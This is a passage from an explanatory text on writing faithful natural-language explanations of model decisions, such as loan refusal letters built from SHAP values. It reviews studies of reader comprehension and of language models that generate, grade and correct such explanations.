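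A rule can pass this test perfectly and still mislead an applicant. In the additive loan model, the value for debt band 4 is +0.14 for everyone, so the rule "band 4 has a value of +0.14" is always correct. But on the peaked scale, moving down to band 3 still raises the risk.

### Testing a generated sentence

A lender can test its own sentences in a similar way on applicants whose data it did not use to train the model or write the rules.

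1. Turn the supporting clauses into conditions and fix them before looking at the results. "Your debt is in the highest band and you missed two payments" could become "debt band 4 and two missed payments". If the letter uses a word such as "high", the program needs the cut-off that defines it.
2. Find all held-out applicants who meet the conditions, and divide their number by the total. This is the case coverage.
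3. Run the model on these applicants and calculate the share whom it refuses. This is the precision of the sentence as a rule.
4. Do the same for all applicants and for each condition alone.
5. For each named feature, change its value to the ones that the reader is likely to consider, keep everything else the same, and record whether the decision changes.

With 2,000 held-out applicants, the results for the loan letter might look like this:

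| Conditions | Applicants | Case coverage | Refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 100% | 680 | 34% |
| Two missed payments | 200 | 10% | 80 | 40% |
| Debt band 4 | 400 | 20% | 280 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | 2% | 38 | 95% |

Two missed payments alone hardly raise the chance of refusal above the 34% for all applicants. Both conditions together look like a good rule, but only 40 people meet them, and the 95% confidence interval for the precision runs from about 83% to 99%. To show with 95% confidence that the precision is at least 95%, the lender would need 59 matching applicants, all of them refused. If it can't find that many, it could generate variants as Anchors does, but that would measure the model's behaviour on people who may not exist.

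The caveat about income can be left out of the rule or added as a third condition. Without it, the rule covers applicants with any income. Adding "income above average" would bring the rule closer to this applicant's situation, but it would match even fewer people. Its precision would probably also be lower, because a high income makes refusal less likely.

The fifth step can give a different answer for each reason in the letter. The applicant's debt is the larger reason, but on the peaked scale, reducing it by one band, to band 3, would raise her estimate to 0.60. Reducing it to band 2 would lower the estimate to 0.10. Suppose a record without missed payments has a SHAP value of −0.02. Removing her two missed payments would then lower the estimate by 0.11, to 0.29, and the lender would approve her, even though missed payments are a poor rule on their own.

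These results describe only the model. In the applicant's life, paying off a debt might also change her income or the number of her cards, and the lender may have replaced the model by the time she applies again.

### Wording that avoids the false inference

The results of these tests determine how much a letter may claim:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | a SHAP value with a reliable sign | "Compared with the average applicant, your debt raised our estimate of your risk." |
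| Rule | precision and case coverage on held-out applicants | "We refuse about 95% of applicants with debt in the highest band and two missed payments. They make up 2% of all applicants." |
| Effect of a change | new runs of the model for this applicant | "If your debt had been in band 2 and everything else the same, we would have approved your application." |

If the lender has only the SHAP values, it should describe the feature's contribution and avoid a bare "because". "Refused because debt is high" links the decision directly to the feature and leaves out the comparison. "Raised our estimate" is closer to what SHAP measures, although readers may still hope that less debt would help. Only tests of readers' predictions can show whether they notice the difference.

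After running the tests, the lender in the loan example could write:

"We refused your application because we estimated your risk of default at 40%, and our limit is 30%. Compared with the average applicant, your debt and your two missed payments raised this estimate. We do not refuse everyone who has missed two payments. If you had missed no payments, we would have approved your application. We would also have approved it if your debt had been in band 2 or below, but not if it had been in band 3."

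## What is given up for readability

The letter that avoids the false rule takes five sentences and names only two of the six features in the lender's model. Everything in it is true, but the applicant doesn't learn that her income counted in her favour. A letter that explained all six features with the same care would be so long that many applicants would stop reading. The lender has to decide how many features to name, whether to include those that counted the other way, and how to describe the size of each contribution. It can also choose more familiar features before training the model.

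### Coverage

Coverage is the share of the total absolute attribution that belongs to the features named in the text:

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{\sum_{j\in M}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j=1}^{p}|\phi_j|}$$

Here $M$ is the set of named features. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, proposed this measure for texts that describe the attributions of single words. In the loan example the total absolute attribution is 0.34, which gives these results:

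| Features named | Coverage | Base value plus named SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Two largest (debt, missed payments) | 68% | 0.43 |
| Three largest (debt, missed payments, income) | 82% | 0.38 |
| Three largest supporting (debt, missed payments, time in job) | 76% | 0.46 |
| All six | 100% | 0.40 |

The last column shows what the estimate would be if only the named features counted. The letter with three supporting features has higher coverage than the letter with the two largest features, but its estimate is further from the true estimate of 0.40 because it leaves out every feature in the applicant's favour. Coverage ignores signs, so it does not reflect this one-sided omission, and it would not change if a letter reversed a feature's sign.

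Feldhus and colleagues counted only positive attributions in their experiment. By that measure, the letter with three supporting features scores 0.26/0.27 = 96%. Reporting support and opposition separately is safer. This letter covers 96% of the support for the refusal and none of the opposition, while the letter with the three largest features covers 85% of the support and 71% of the opposition.

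Low coverage isn't always the writer's fault. If twenty features contributed equally, a text that named three of them would cover only 15% of the total attribution. The writer should then tell the reader that the decision had many small causes.

A program may also accept lower coverage to get a phrase that reads better. Suppose a film review receives attributions of 0.40 for "waste", 0.30 for "dull" and 0.10 for "complete", and the total absolute attribution is 1. Naming "waste" and "dull" covers 70% of the total. Naming "complete waste" covers only 50%, but it is easier to recognise in the review. Feldhus and colleagues designed templates that favour such phrases for this reason.

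### How many features to name

In the loan example, the three smallest features together add only 18 percentage points of coverage. Naming them would make the letter much longer but give the applicant little more information.

Little research has tested how many features an explanation should include. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and others, in which the largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16 concepts per explanation, and accuracy was highest with at most eight. Those explanations were for image models, and things visible in a picture are probably easier to take in than a list of financial facts. For tabular data, *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) says that researchers still have to test how the size of an explanation affects people's performance and response time.

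In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's output from five features. Students who saw signed attributions as bars often looked only at the largest ones, but considered the smaller bars when the total was close to zero. The right number of features may therefore depend on the case. Two may be enough when they clearly outweigh the rest, but when large features nearly cancel out, the small ones determine whether the total is positive or negative.

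Bin Rawshan and colleagues also built a computer model of such readers. When it received signed attributions, its predictions improved as the number of features rose from one to nine. This is weak evidence for longer texts, because the model adds up every attribution it receives and doesn't account for readers losing patience.

A simple rule would be to add features until coverage reaches 80%, up to a maximum of four. For the loan applicant, the program would stop after three. With twenty equal features, it would stop at four, with 20% coverage, and the text should then mention the many small causes.

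### Whether to mention opposing features

Bin Rawshan and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 335 people recruited online predicted which of two labels a model gave. One group saw no explanation, another saw only the supporting scores, with every opposing score set to zero, and a third saw the signed attributions. When the explanations were on the screen, people who saw signed attributions did significantly better than those who saw no explanation, but only marginally better than those who saw supporting scores alone.

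The groups differed more in how they seemed to reason. The researchers fitted their computer model to each person's answers to find the most likely strategy. Among people shown signed attributions, everyone whose answers weren't best explained by guessing seemed to add the attributions up. With supporting scores alone, only 37–39% seemed to add them up, depending on the dataset, and 22–35% seemed to ignore the explanation.

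This is a reason to show directions, but it applies less to refusal letters. The signed bars pointed towards one label or the other, so participants could add them up to get the answer, whereas a refusal letter already states the outcome.

The main reason to include opposing features in the applicant's letter is balance. Adding one clause about income raises the coverage from 68% to 82%. It also lets her check a figure that counted in her favour, which matters if the lender recorded her income as lower than it is. The clause could make a clear refusal look like a close one, but the letter can prevent this by giving the estimate and the limit.

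### Heatmaps, extracts, templates and fluent text

The 2023 version of the study by Feldhus and colleagues compared four ways of presenting attributions. The model was BERT, a language model from 2018, in one version that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and another that sorted news articles into four topics. Integrated Gradients gave each word an attribution. Participants saw one of these explanations with each text:

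- a heatmap that coloured every word according to its attribution
- an extract that a separately trained model had chosen (for film reviews only)
- a template filled with the words and phrases that had high attributions, such as "The words … are most important"
- a text by GPT-3.5, which had received every word with its score in brackets

The ten participants had studied computational linguistics but had little or no experience with such explanations. They guessed which label BERT had given and rated the explanation from 1 to 7. The guesses measured simulatability, which is how well someone can predict a model's output after reading the explanation.

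| Measure | Heatmap | Extract | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses, films | 91% | 86% | 88% | 94% |
| Correct guesses, news | 80% | – | 80% | 78% |
| Correct guesses when BERT was wrong, films | 74% | 58% | 64% | 85% |
| Correct guesses when BERT was wrong, news | 70% | – | 69% | 65% |
| Helpfulness, films | 4.73 | 4.19 | 4.46 | 5.80 |
| Helpfulness, news | 5.26 | – | 4.65 | 5.63 |
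| Ease of understanding, films | 4.35 | 4.00 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| Ease of understanding, news | 5.02 | – | 4.90 | 5.77 |

The templates were faithful to the attributions by design, because the program copied the words it had selected. But readers found them less helpful than the heatmaps for both kinds of text. They found the templates easier to understand than the heatmaps only for the film reviews. GPT-3.5's texts received the highest ratings throughout, although one changed "good premise" to "bad premise".

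The experiment can show which formats people like, but it is less informative about how much the explanations help. Participants could read the review itself, and a person who recognises a negative review will usually guess BERT's label without any explanation. The experiment had no group without explanations to measure how often this happens.

Cases where BERT was wrong are a harder test, because the obvious answer is then incorrect. For films, GPT-3.5's texts did much better than the templates in these cases, at 85% against 64%. Part of this advantage may come from the prompt, which included the label BERT had chosen. The researchers removed the label and close synonyms from the finished texts, but an argument for a negative verdict can reveal the verdict without using the word. On news, which has four possible labels, GPT-3.5's texts did worse than the templates. People who guessed wrongly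 on news still rated GPT-3.5's texts 5.10 for ease.

On cases where the template had above-average coverage, participants' accuracy with templates rose from 88% to 92% for films and from 80% to 85% for news. Accuracy with heatmaps rose by about as much, although a heatmap always shows every word, so the increase is weak evidence that naming more of the attribution helps readers. These predictions were probably easier because they depended on only a few words, which is also how Feldhus and colleagues interpret the result.

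Feldhus and colleagues also trained another language model, T5, to reproduce BERT's label from the explanation alone. On news articles, T5 was right 92% of the time with templates and 69% with GPT-3.5's texts. On film reviews, it was right 94% and 81% of the time. The researchers take this to confirm that GPT-3.5's texts are less faithful. The comparison may be unfair, however, because GPT-3.5's texts were probably tested on harder cases. Their scores correspond exactly to 83 of 120 articles and 65 of 80 reviews. Those totals match the sets used with the human participants, in which the researchers had deliberately included many of BERT's mistakes. The templates' scores don't fit those totals.

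Eight of the participants also answered a questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5. They agreed that the templates were concise and quick to read (4.00) but not that GPT-3.5's texts were (2.38). They saw little use in numeric scores, rating them 2.63 for the templates and 2.38 for GPT-3.5's texts, and valued context and associations more (4.00 and 4.50). Eight people are too few to settle whether numbers or words are better, but the result is consistent with the study by Forrest and colleagues, in which percentages also caused trouble.

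The questionnaire asked about attribution scores, not about facts such as an income of 52,000. An applicant needs to see her recorded income to check it, but she can't interpret a score of "−0.05" without the base value and the scale. Still, by replacing the scores with words, the loan letter loses the information that the debt contributed about one and a half times as much as the missed payments.

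Changing an explanation's format may not reduce the reader's workload. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested three formats, including rules and a visual one, with 213 people who worked with an automatic method for finding good settings. It found no significant difference in overall workload between the formats.

### A quoted sentence or a fluent rewrite

In the experiment by Feldhus and colleagues, the templates and GPT-3.5's texts differed in content as well as style. Hong and Roth (2026) came closer to separating content from style in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, where they gave the same selected evidence to a template and to a language model that rewrote it as one fluent sentence.

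The experiment used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. One of three small language models answered the first question in each pair. A method based on SHAP then estimated which sentence in the passage, and which words in that sentence, had influenced the answer most. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, acting as the reader, had to predict what the small model would answer to the second question, first without an explanation and then with one.

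The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions:

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template with the top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Template with the top sentence and a word from it | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Template with the top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Fluent rewrite | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |

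The word-level template barely helped, and one of the printed examples shows why. A model had to name the person who patented an engine in 1805, and the template gave "Arthur" as the most important word. Naming more words made little difference. Using three sentences instead of one raised the sentence template's average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points, although for two of the three models the gain first fell when the second sentence was added.

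The weak result for the rewrite is more surprising, since it was only about six words shorter on average than the sentence template. The reason is probably that GPT-5-mini, acting as the reader, did not have the passage. Hong and Roth say that the reader has it, but the prompts they print contain only the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. A quoted sentence therefore gives the reader part of the missing passage. In the engine example, the full sentence also mentions that Arthur Woolf invented a method to reduce heating and cooling in 1804, while the rewrite keeps only the patent. A reader asked about 1804 could find the answer in the template but not in the rewrite.

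Hong and Roth tested randomly chosen sentences as a comparison. For Llama, these added 4.5 points on average, compared with 16.9 for the top sentence, so the choice of sentence matters, not just the additional text. But a sentence that is important for one question may also be more likely to contain the answer to another, which would help the reader without giving it any information about how the model works.

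The size of the gains depends heavily on which model reads the explanations. When DeepSeek-R1 predicted Llama's answers, the sentence template added 3.9 points and the rewrite 0.6. The sentence template still did better, but its lead shrank from about 15 points to 3. The template with a sentence and a word contained the whole top sentence, yet with GPT-5-mini it gave only about half the sentence template's gain for Llama. With DeepSeek-R1, the two templates did equally well.

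In a separate test, Hong and Roth trained a smaller model to imitate the three models' answers, with or without the explanations in its training data. The sentence templates changed its accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points. This suggests that the templates contained useful information for the question being answered but little about how the three models behave.

The experiment shows that a rewrite can lose useful detail even when its instructions forbid adding anything. It had no human participants, so it can't show what people would find clear. A loan letter could lose detail in the same way. "Your debt was an important factor" reads well but doesn't tell the applicant that their debt is in the highest band, which they could check. The standard US reason "length of employment" has the same weakness as the word-level template.

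### Technical or familiar features

A short, complete text can still be hard to understand if it mentions unfamiliar features. Rossberg and colleagues tried to solve this before training the model. They used the telephone customer data and a second dataset of medical measurements, used to predict whether a person smokes.

The researchers first asked people to rate how understandable each feature was, collecting about 30 ratings per feature. They then ranked the features by how much they helped a random forest (a model built from many decision trees) and kept the top nine for the telephone data and the top eight for the medical data. From these they chose the five most understandable. A comparison model used the five most informative features, whether or not people understood them.

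For the medical data, the more familiar set contained height, age, gender, haemoglobin and weight. The informative set had two laboratory values, Gtp (a liver enzyme) and serum creatinine, in place of age and weight. The choice made almost no difference to balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of correct predictions for people with and without the outcome:

| Data | All features | Five most informative | Five more familiar |
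|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone customers | 73.3% | 75.35% | 75.25% |
| Smokers | 83.1% | 75.40% | 75.54% |

The first column shows that going from 24 features to five lowered balanced accuracy on the medical data by more than seven points, a loss that can't be seen by comparing only the two small models. Of the people whom the full model labelled as smokers, 71% did smoke, compared with 56% for the five-feature model with more familiar features. That smaller model also found more of the smokers (95% instead of 87%), so part of the difference arises because it predicts smoking more often. The comparison is also inexact because the researchers tuned the small models but not the full one. Still, limiting the model to five features to keep the text to five seems to have reduced accuracy on one of the two datasets, while choosing familiar features for those five did not.

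The researchers tested the resulting texts in two ways. In one test, 60 people saw pairs of texts about the same person, one from each model, and chose the text they understood better. They chose the text with more familiar features in 185 of 300 comparisons for the telephone data and 200 of 300 for the medical data. After adjusting for differences between participants, the estimated probability of choosing that text was 64.5% (95% interval 55.3–72.8%) for the telephone data and about 72% (59.3–81.3%) for the medical data.

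In the other test, 59 people rated texts one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. The texts with more familiar features scored 1.03 points higher for the telephone data and 0.08 points higher for the medical data, and neither difference was significant. Rossberg and colleagues point out that the study was small and used an unvalidated scale. But the medical result is fairly precise, since its 95% interval rules out an advantage of more than about one point.

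The two results are compatible because people who see two texts side by side can consistently prefer one even if the difference is small. An applicant receives only one letter, so the ratings are closer to her situation. Neither test measured whether readers understood the model better, since nobody had to predict an output or answer questions about the text.

The familiar features may also have won for reasons other than being easier to understand. Three of the eight questions in the understandability scale ask whether the feature should be used, whether it is important and whether its influence is fair, so a high score can mean that people approve of a feature. A model trained on such features would produce explanations that seem reasonable but are not necessarily clearer.

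### Omissions and errors

With this approach, readability and faithfulness to the attributions don't conflict, because a text that names all five features has 100% coverage. They could conflict if the writer simplified the feature names after training. "Gtp, a liver enzyme" is easier to read than "Gtp" and equally correct. "Poor liver health" is even easier to read, but it is a medical claim that neither the model nor the SHAP values support.

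A letter that omits the age of the oldest account is incomplete, but the rest of it is still true. If a rewrite wrongly lists income as a reason for refusal, the letter contains a false statement that the applicant cannot detect from the letter alone.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, measured how much error readers can tolerate. They showed 200 people random-looking curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether a particular section contained a peak or a valley. Highlighting marked the section, but for some groups the researchers shifted it so that it overlapped the right place by only 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more curves:

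| Overlap with the right section | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The difference between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, but at 70% the highlighting was nearly useless, and reducing the overlap further made little difference. No participant with an overlap of 70% or less got more than 75% right. Even with perfect highlighting, many participants scored close to chance, so a correct explanation does not guarantee understanding.

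These percentages don't measure coverage, because the shifted highlighting was partly in the wrong place, whereas a letter with 82% coverage can be right about every feature it names. The experiment also used curves rather than text. Still, its result is a reason to shorten a letter by dropping small features before accepting any change to a sign or value.

The lender can recover most of what a short letter leaves out by adding a table. Readers of the table in the study by Forrest and colleagues were better than readers of the text at finding the factors in the applicant's favour, so the table would not be there only for experts. The letter could then begin:

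"We refused your application mainly because your debt is in the highest band and you missed two payments. Compared with the average applicant, your income of 52,000 counted in your favour. Three other factors had smaller effects. The table below shows whether each of the six factors raised or lowered our estimate of your risk."

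## When a language model writes the explanation

A language model writes more fluently than a template, but it writes new text for each case, and nothing ensures that the text matches the SHAP table. Its most common error is to present a factor that counted in a person's favour as a reason for the decision against them.

### From the prompt to the text

Van den Bulck and colleagues, at the University of Antwerp, tested five language models on this task in late October 2026. Their prompt, the written input to the language model, states the prediction and the decision and asks for an explanation. It then has five parts:

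1. A description of the data and of the predicted outcome. It also says that the predictive model did not use protected attributes, which are traits such as sex, age and race.
2. The meaning of SHAP values. A positive value pushes towards the unfavourable outcome, a negative value pushes towards the favourable one, and a larger absolute value means a stronger influence.
3. The person's value for every feature, with the average or distribution among people who got the favourable outcome. The predicted probability and the decision threshold follow.
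4. The three features with the largest absolute SHAP values, in order, with those values.
5. The task. The text must explain the probability, the decision, the direction of each of the three features and what the person should do next. It may have up to 250 words and must not print SHAP values.

In one printed example, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote an explanation of a loan refusal from the German Credit data. The text gives the estimated risk as 70% and the limit as 25%. It lists the 48-month loan period and low account balance as reasons for the refusal, and the applicant's credit history as a factor in their favour. The values, directions and order are all correct.

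The text then advises the applicant to ask for a loan closer to 18 months and perhaps for a smaller amount. The prompt does not show what the estimate would be with a shorter loan. The amount was not among the top three features, so the language model had no SHAP value for it. Only new runs of the credit model could show whether the advice is good, and none of the study's measures checks this.

The averages in the third part could also cause mistakes. They describe people who got the favourable outcome, whereas the SHAP values are probably measured against all the training data. In the earlier income example, a language model would receive an income of 52,000, an average of 60,000 for approved applicants and a SHAP value of −0.05. It could easily write that the income was too low. The study did not test how often this happens.

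### Comparing the text with the SHAP table

A second language model, the extractor, turns the finished text back into data. The Antwerp study used Grok 4.20 from xAI, which made none of the five writers. The extractor received the text and a list of feature names, but not the SHAP values. It recorded the name, rank, direction and value of the three features that the text presented as most important, and the values of any other features mentioned. An ordinary program then compared these entries with the original table.

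Let $s_j$, $r_j$ and $v_j$ be the sign, rank and value that the text gives for feature $j$, and let an asterisk mark the correct ones. Sign accuracy (SA), rank accuracy (RA) and value accuracy (VA) are

$$\text{SA}=\frac{1}{|K_s|}\sum_{j\in K_s}\mathbf{1}[s_j=s_j^*]$$

$$\text{RA}=\frac{1}{|K_r|}\sum_{j\in K_r}\mathbf{1}[r_j=r_j^*]$$

$$\text{VA}=\frac{1}{|K_v|}\sum_{j\in K_v}\mathbf{1}[v_j=v_j^*]$$

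Each $K$ is the set of features for which the extractor found an entry of that kind, so missing entries don't count. $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two entries match and 0 otherwise. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) instead divide by all the features and count missing entries as correct.

Suppose a text about the loan applicant correctly puts her debt in the highest band, wrongly gives her income as 25,000, and says she missed "several" payments. Its value accuracy is 1/2 by the first method and 2/3 by the second. Scores from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable, and vague wording can raise a score under the second method.

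Both methods count a swap of two features as two rank errors. The Antwerp study measures sign accuracy only for the top three features, so giving the wrong direction for a fourth doesn't change the score.

The extractor can make mistakes too. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked its entries for 100 randomly chosen texts by hand and found 94 fully correct. The other six contained three wrong values, one wrong direction, one wrong choice of the top three features and one missed probability. One wrong direction in about 300 hardly matters when a writer gets a quarter of them wrong, but the extractor's mistakes could be a noticeable part of the total for the best writer, which has errors in only about 1.4% of directions.

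### Five writers, four datasets

The study used four public datasets. For each one, the researchers trained a random forest without the protected attributes and selected 100 people who received an unfavourable prediction.

| People in the data | Predicted outcome | Decision to explain | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| German loan applicants | bad credit risk | loan refused | 0.25 |
| Saudi employees | leaving the company | promotion refused | 0.40 |
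| Portuguese school students | failing the final year | compulsory remedial classes | 0.10 |
| Law students | failing the bar exam | admission refused | 0.50 |

Only the loan decision follows naturally from the prediction. The researchers invented the other decisions, so a language model had to explain, for example, why an employer would refuse to promote someone who might leave.

These were the results when the prompt included the protected attributes:

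| Language model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy, German Credit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% |

Copying a value is evidently much easier than reporting its direction correctly. GPT-4o mini stated more than 95% of the values correctly but gave the wrong direction for more than a quarter of the top features, almost one per text. A reader who checks the values against her own records would find nearly all of them correct and might then trust the directions too.

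In 86% of the sign errors, the text presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two small models, Ministral 14B and GPT-4o mini, made this mistake with more than half of favourable features (51–59%), compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 82% of the rank errors, the text listed the correct three features in the wrong order.

The study used one English prompt and generated each text once, at the least random setting. The two OpenAI models date from July 2024 and April 2025, so newer models may well do better.

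### Why favourable features become reasons for refusal

Van den Bulck and colleagues read the incorrect texts behind the differences between social groups and found two main causes.

The first is that the language model follows common expectations instead of the SHAP value. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of work experience always pushed the prediction towards the favourable outcome. GPT-4o mini wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that more experience goes with stability and commitment. In the German Credit data, it never correctly described three values that sound bad but were favourable: having no checking account, having no known savings, and a credit history labelled "critical".

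He and Martens found the same problem in explanations of predictions about school students. In one case, a lack of family support had a SHAP value that pushed the prediction towards passing, but the text described it as a disadvantage. Such errors hide SHAP values with unexpected signs, which could reveal a fault in the model.

The second cause is that the language model invents a reason when none of the top features supports the decision. This happened mainly with the students. In 33% of their cases, all three top features pushed towards passing, although the decision was to send the student to remedial classes. Ministral 14B and Mistral Large then described favourable features as risks. For example, students who had never failed a class could read that their record showed past "challenges".

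These students resemble the clinic's patient whose risk was below average but above the threshold. The researchers had set the thresholds to get enough unfavourable decisions, and 0.10 is low. If the average risk was already above the threshold, the language model could not have included this in a student's explanation, because the prompt gave the threshold but not the base value. Adding the base value and a ready-made sentence for this situation to the prompt might prevent many of the inventions, but the researchers did not test this.

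GPT-4o mini also sometimes changed the facts. For Saudi employees who had received outside job offers, it wrote that they had received few, which was the most common answer among employees with the favourable outcome. It added that having few offers could show a lack of confidence in their current role.

### Unequal errors

The researchers produced the texts with three versions of the prompt. One gave the person's true protected attributes, one left them out, and one changed a single attribute while keeping everything else the same. A difference between two groups that remains when the attributes are missing must come from the groups' other features, whereas a difference that appears when only the label changes is caused by the label.

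Most of the sign errors depended on the features. In the Saudi data, 53% of women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of men, so GPT-4o mini's error affected women more often. The model gave the correct direction for the most important feature to 37% of women and 70% of men. The gap was similar between younger employees (34%) and older ones (67%). When the researchers relabelled the younger employees as older, their figure barely changed (32%).

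Students in poor health more often had every top feature in their favour (44%, against 25% of those in good health). With the protected attributes left out, Ministral 14B's sign accuracy was 56% for students in poor health and 75% for the others. Mistral Large's was 83% and 92%.

Leaving out the attributes could even introduce errors. In the Saudi data, GPT-4o mini's value accuracy for women fell from 95.6% to 84.2% when the attributes were removed from the prompt. The study does not explain the drop, and the result needs repeating because there was only one text per case.

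Differences in content and tone came mostly from the demographic labels. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained why law-school applicants were refused, it sometimes added that gender and race had played no role. It did so for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the share fell to 10%.

The disclaimer is true, but it takes up part of the 250 words. The texts for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the prompt included race, and 28.0% when it did not. GPT-4o mini made a worse mistake with the students. It mentioned health for 28% of those in poor health and 2% of the others, and in nearly half of these mentions it claimed that health affected the outcome, even though the prompt included a statement that the predictive model had not used health.

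The researchers also scored each text by subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive words and dividing by the total of the two. GPT-4.1's texts for boys scored 0.37 and those for girls scored 0.44. Relabelling the girls as boys lowered their score to 0.36.

The study reports 19 significant differences in faithfulness, 34 in which features the texts mention, and 6 in tone. These counts overstate the number of separate problems. For instance, Claude's disclaimer mentions gender and race together, so the study counts the same gap of 38% against 12% as three findings. None of the 19 differences in faithfulness involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, but Claude accounts for 17 of the 34 differences in what the texts mention.

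Some differences are reasonable. Above-average grades were more common among women who applied to law school, so their texts mentioned grades more often. A difference that appears only when a label changes is much harder to defend.

### An automatic grader

Explingo, a 2024 system by Zytek and colleagues, was an early attempt to catch errors before anyone reads the text. One copy of GPT-4o writes the explanation and another grades it. The first copy receives the top features with their values and SHAP values, a note on the format, and a sentence about what the model being explained predicts. The user also supplies roughly three to five sample explanations, and the first copy imitates their style.

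A language model can copy faults from the samples along with their style. One of the paper's samples says that a child is less likely to pass partly because male students tend to fail more often. A SHAP value for one boy does not establish this general claim, but a language model that imitates the sample could make similar ones in every text.

The grader gives each text 0 or 1 for accuracy and between 0 and 2 for completeness. It also grades how well the style matches the samples, and a program scores length by counting words. The user sets the weight of each grade and can replace texts that have a low total with the usual SHAP chart.

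Zytek and colleagues tested the accuracy grade on 50 texts, of which 34 were accurate, 8 contained a wrong value and 8 a wrong direction. At first, the grader regularly missed wrong directions when the values were correct. Its grades became more accurate after the researchers added an instruction about directions and prompted it to reason step by step.

Eight texts with wrong directions are too few to show that the grader is reliable. A grader that misses three in ten such errors would still catch all eight about 6% of the time. The system also grades each text five times and checks that at least four grades agree, which they always did in the experiments. This agreement is only weak evidence of reliability, because the same model with the same prompt could repeat the same mistake.

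### Sending errors back for correction

He and Martens built a system that corrects texts instead of hiding them. One language model writes the text. An evaluator then extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from it, and a program compares them with the SHAP table. The first model receives the errors and revises the text. In some versions, a critic also supplies the correct entries, or another language model suggests improvements to the style.

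They tested the system on 20 cases from each of five datasets: students, football matches, German Credit, diabetes and stroke. An older DeepSeek model wrote the first 100 texts, each explaining four features. The researchers used the least faithful of four runs to leave room for improvement, so the starting texts were worse than usual. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both writer and evaluator, the number of texts with reported errors changed as follows:

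| Feedback to the writer | Start | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features have errors, and of what kind | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Corrections summarised by a language model | 30 | 13 | 9 |
| Corrections written by fixed rules | 30 | 10 | 8 |
| Summarised corrections and advice on style | 30 | 20 | 28 |
| Rule-based corrections and advice on style | 30 | 22 | 25 |

The first row's lead over the next two comes partly from how the evaluator handled vague wording. Many of the remaining errors it counted in those two rows were texts with the correct order but vague wording. If one factor "slightly" helped and another gave a "minor" boost, it is unclear which is meant to rank higher. The detailed corrections allowed changes only to the order, so the vague words stayed. With the simpler feedback, Claude sometimes replaced them with phrases such as "the second most impactful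 factor".

With detailed corrections, DeepSeek-V3.2 left reported errors in 5 texts instead of 14. In 10 of those 14, the feedback had named the error without saying what to write in its place.

Advice on style undid much of the progress. To improve flow, the style adviser might suggest grouping all the favourable features, which breaks the order of importance. It also sometimes suggested changing a feature's direction to fit common sense. The system therefore needs a final check against the SHAP table after any style edit.

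Most language models improved little after two revisions, and after nine, nearly all the reported errors were the evaluator's own mistakes. A majority vote among five evaluators reduced the number of Claude's texts with reported errors from three to one, but made DeepSeek's results worse in several versions because the other voters were less accurate. Naming eight features instead of four made the order harder to get right. Claude's final rank accuracy with rule-based corrections fell from 96.0% to 93.9%, and Mistral Medium's from 98.0% to 80.8%.

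The evaluator that guides the corrections also produces the final score. If it misses a wrong direction, the writer never corrects the error and the evaluator scores the text as faithful. An earlier test with a different extractor had found no such cases, so He and Martens left them out of their analysis. Checking a sample of the accepted texts by hand would be a stronger test.

### What raises the scores

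Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, had three language models write 660 explanations of forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. They used four forecasting models and eight ways of writing the prompt, which contained SHAP values, LIME values or neither. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 then graded the explanations from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and no people took part.

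The choice of language model mattered most. It explained 20% of the variation in accuracy, 25% in relevance to laypeople, 38% in helpfulness and 50% in relevance to experts. DeepSeek-R1's texts had the highest average grade (4.66), ahead of GPT-4o's (4.29) and Llama-3-8B's (3.90). Since DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the judges, its lead may be somewhat inflated.

Adding SHAP values hardly changed the average accuracy grade, which was 4.53 with them and 4.49 without. The judges checked only whether a text correctly repeated the information in its prompt, and they were instructed not to penalise missing information. So a text without SHAP values could get full marks and still give no evidence about why the model made its forecast. Adding SHAP values slightly improved relevance to experts, from 3.78 to 3.97.

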